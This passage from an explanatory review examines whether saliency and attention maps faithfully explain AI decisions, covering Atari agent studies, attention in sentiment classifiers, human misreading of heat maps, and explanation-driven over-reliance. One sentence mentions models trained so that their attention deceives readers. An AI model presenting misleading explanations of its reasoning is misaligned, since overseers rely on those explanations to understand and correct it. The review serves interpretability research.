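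They also tested the maps. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they pasted a fish into the picture at a time and place where none normally appears. The agent attended to the fish, turned and fired, then fired again when the fish survived. In four other tests, each in a different game, they set to zero every weight below a tenth of the largest, and the agent played about as well as before. When they blurred small parts of the screen, the agent's output changed most where the blur was roughly in the same place as its attention.

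These tests are good evidence that the agent uses the regions it attends to, but they don't test whether it scans routes or sets trip wires. The image network mixes information between neighbouring positions and over time before the attention weights apply, so a bright patch of empty corridor may carry information about a ghost nearby or a ghost seen earlier. To test the trip wires directly, one could paste bullets just inside and just outside the bright spots and record when the ship moves. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

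### Changing the game to test a reading

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Nine claims, including five from Mott and colleagues, relied on attention maps, and by the survey's count none of the nine had such evidence.

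In one of the three exceptions, saliency maps had suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so the researchers tested this by putting an extra pellet beside a route it knew. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as in training, which is consistent with memorisation. Other claims could not be tested as stated, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

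Atrey and colleagues then trained an agent on the Atari games Breakout and Amidar and wrote down three explanations that its saliency maps seemed to support. They tested each explanation by changing the state of the game. Their maps came from gradients, blurring and object masking, so the results are about how people read heat maps, not attention weights in particular.

| What the maps suggested | Change to the game | Result |
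|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent aims the ball at a gap in the bricks | Moved the bricks sideways, in one test with the ball and paddle too | The highlight on the gap grew or faded depending on where the gap was |
| In Amidar, the agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Reset, randomised, froze or counted down the displayed score | The agent earned less, but the highlight on the score hardly changed |
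| In Amidar, the agent watches enemies that come close | Moved enemies nearer or further away | The highlight on an enemy had almost nothing to do with its distance |

The researchers' reading that close enemies were brighter failed most clearly. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

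The Breakout result is less conclusive. It is evidence against the agent having a general habit of looking for gaps, but Atrey and colleagues measured the highlight but not where the ball went. The agent might still have aimed at the moved gap while the map changed for some other reason. Recording the agent's shots would settle whether it did.

Changing the displayed score in Amidar lowered the agent's reward, so the agent did depend on it. But the highlight on the score looked much the same whether the reward fell a little or a lot, so it couldn't show how the agent used the number. It would also be wrong to read the highlight as credit, because the display earns no points and, like the key icon in the earlier example, only records what the agent has already done.

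Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour and form hypotheses about it, not to explain it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically inspect maps by eye for one agent in a few situations, and identifies only two studies that analysed them systematically.

### Guessing an agent's goal

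In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which goal the agent had. Each screen appeared with all four agents, so people couldn't identify the goal from the screen alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

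| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident or very confident |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% |
| Forecast of the agent's coming rewards | 34.9% | 37% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 24% |

With 400 answers per explanation, the saliency map's score was indistinguishable from guessing. The errors were systematic, and for every goal the most common answer among people who saw the map was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, they most often answered that it wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume an agent with a given goal would look at what they would look at themselves.

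The map may have been accurate despite the low score, because a correct picture of what influenced one move may reveal little about an agent's goal. People still drew conclusions from the map, and they were confident in nearly half of their answers.

### Sensible highlights on the wrong words

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) measured both how sensible a text classifier's attention looked to people and whether it matched what the model used. The classifier, an LSTM, judges how one party in a sentence feels about another. In the main dataset, MPQA, annotators had marked the words that express the feeling, such as "dissatisfaction over" in a sentence about China and Taiwan. Zhong and colleagues trained one version of the model to learn its attention weights in the usual way and another with an added penalty that pushed attention towards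 the marked words. The penalty raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7%.

Crowdworkers saw the attention maps of both versions for sentences that both had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, they found the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9%. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

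To find the word that mattered most to the model, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and looked for the largest drop in the model's confidence. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, in order of attention, to reach that word. With the trained attention, this took 17 words on average. The words ranked above the most influential one held 69% of the attention, compared with an expected 50% for a random order. Both results were worse than chance, although people had found this attention sensible.

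The two results are compatible because the crowdworkers never saw what happened when a word was replaced. They compared the highlights with their own idea of which words express the feeling, and the penalty had trained the attention to highlight those words. But the model can still base its decision on other words, since an LSTM can carry information from them into the vectors of the highlighted words.

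Suppose the model puts a weight of 0.6 on "dissatisfaction", 0.3 on "over" and 0.1 on all the other words together. Replacing "dissatisfaction" lowers its confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, but replacing "Taiwan" lowers it to 0.5. The map looks right to a reader, yet anyone who looked for the most influential word in order of attention weight would go through 90% of the attention before reaching "Taiwan". Pruthi and colleagues trained models to deceive, but this can happen without such training.

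Plausible attention can also be faithful. On a second dataset, GFBF, where the marked phrases averaged fewer than two words, the same penalty cut the number of words to check from 8.5 to 2.0 when the model's prediction was correct. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer phrases in MPQA contain words the model doesn't need, such as "over". Ratings alone would not have shown this difference between the datasets.

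*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a more recent study of training with explanations, similarly found that the training objectives that made explanations most plausible differed from those that most reduced models' reliance on shortcuts. Shortcuts are features that predict the right answer in training for the wrong reason.

### Misreading the highlights themselves

Even a faithful map can mislead people if they misjudge the weights it displays. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of 150 short reviews at random and asked 50 people how important a given word was to the model. Although the colour showed the word's importance, its length also affected the 7,500 ratings, and people tended to rate shorter words as less important. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed this effect.

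*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the effect of length using sentences from Wikipedia, and found that the colour of neighbouring words also changed the ratings. When colours were assigned at random, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour could make a word seem less important. A heat map over a model's reasoning may therefore mislead readers about the weights before they infer anything about credit.

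People may not like the display they read most accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts sort 1,000 research articles by type of study, with help from a transformer. The interface highlighted words by their attention weights in the last layer, averaged over heads. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlights 2.58 out of 5 when the weights were shown as background colour and 1.75 when they were shown as bars. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4.

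Five experts are too few to say much about doctors in general. But the weights came from the same model however they were displayed, so the difference in ratings can't reflect a difference in faithfulness.

### Trust and reliance

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether heat maps help people judge when to trust a model. They assigned 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool to nine groups. Every group saw bird photographs and the predictions of VGG-16, an image classifier. One group got no explanations, and five got heat maps, with a different method for each group. The other three got explanations based, respectively, on concepts such as stripes, features that were present or missing, and changes that would have altered the prediction.

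Participants then predicted whether the model would classify new images correctly. Positive trust is the share of the model's successes that they predicted, and negative trust is the share of its failures that they predicted. If the model gets 80 of 100 images right, and someone predicts 60 of those successes and 5 of the 20 failures, the scores are 75% and 25%. Reliance is proportional to their sum, which is 100% here. Someone who guesses without looking at the images also averages about 100%, however often they guess that the model will be right, so only a higher sum indicates understanding.

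Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the heat map groups and the group without explanations. Explanations based on concepts or on altered predictions did significantly better than the heat maps. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. In a further test, people were no better at telling a more reliable network from a less reliable one with heat maps than without any explanation.

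The title does not follow from these results. VGG-16 is a convolutional network without attention weights, and the five methods make their maps in other ways, such as from gradients or by hiding parts of the image. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any map of important regions. They chose image classification because they assumed that such maps are faithful there, so the study doesn't test faithfulness. The results suggest that heat maps did little to help newcomers predict a bird classifier's mistakes, though with about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

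Explanations can also make people trust a model when they shouldn't. *HoT* (2025) had language models highlight key facts in their own answers, and asked 63 students to judge whether each answer was correct. The model writes these highlights as part of its text, so they are not attention weights. Students who saw the highlights took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognised more of the correct answers (84.5% instead of 78.8%) but fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% instead of 72.2%).

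At these rates, the highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The gain when the model is right could be chance, given how much the students varied, but the loss when it is wrong is less likely to be.

Studies of other kinds of explanation have found similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles were more accurate when they saw an AI's answer. Adding the AI's explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

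### What human studies can measure

Some studies measure only how plausible people find a map. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants answered yes or no to whether a game agent's saliency map was reasonable and fitted their own understanding.

Asking people to predict the model's behaviour is a better test because their answers can be wrong. But as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) explains, this measures how useful an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter would score well because sensible highlights signal a correct prediction. A faithful map could score badly if readers misjudged its colours or didn't know how to use it.

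A researcher could show one group of people a reward predictor's real attention map of an episode and another group the same map with its weights shuffled, then ask both groups which step the predictor needs most. If the first group did better, the real map would be giving people useful information about the predictor. The researcher would still have to delete steps from the predictor's input to know which answers were right, and those answers would identify the steps most relevant to the prediction, not the steps that deserve credit for the reward.
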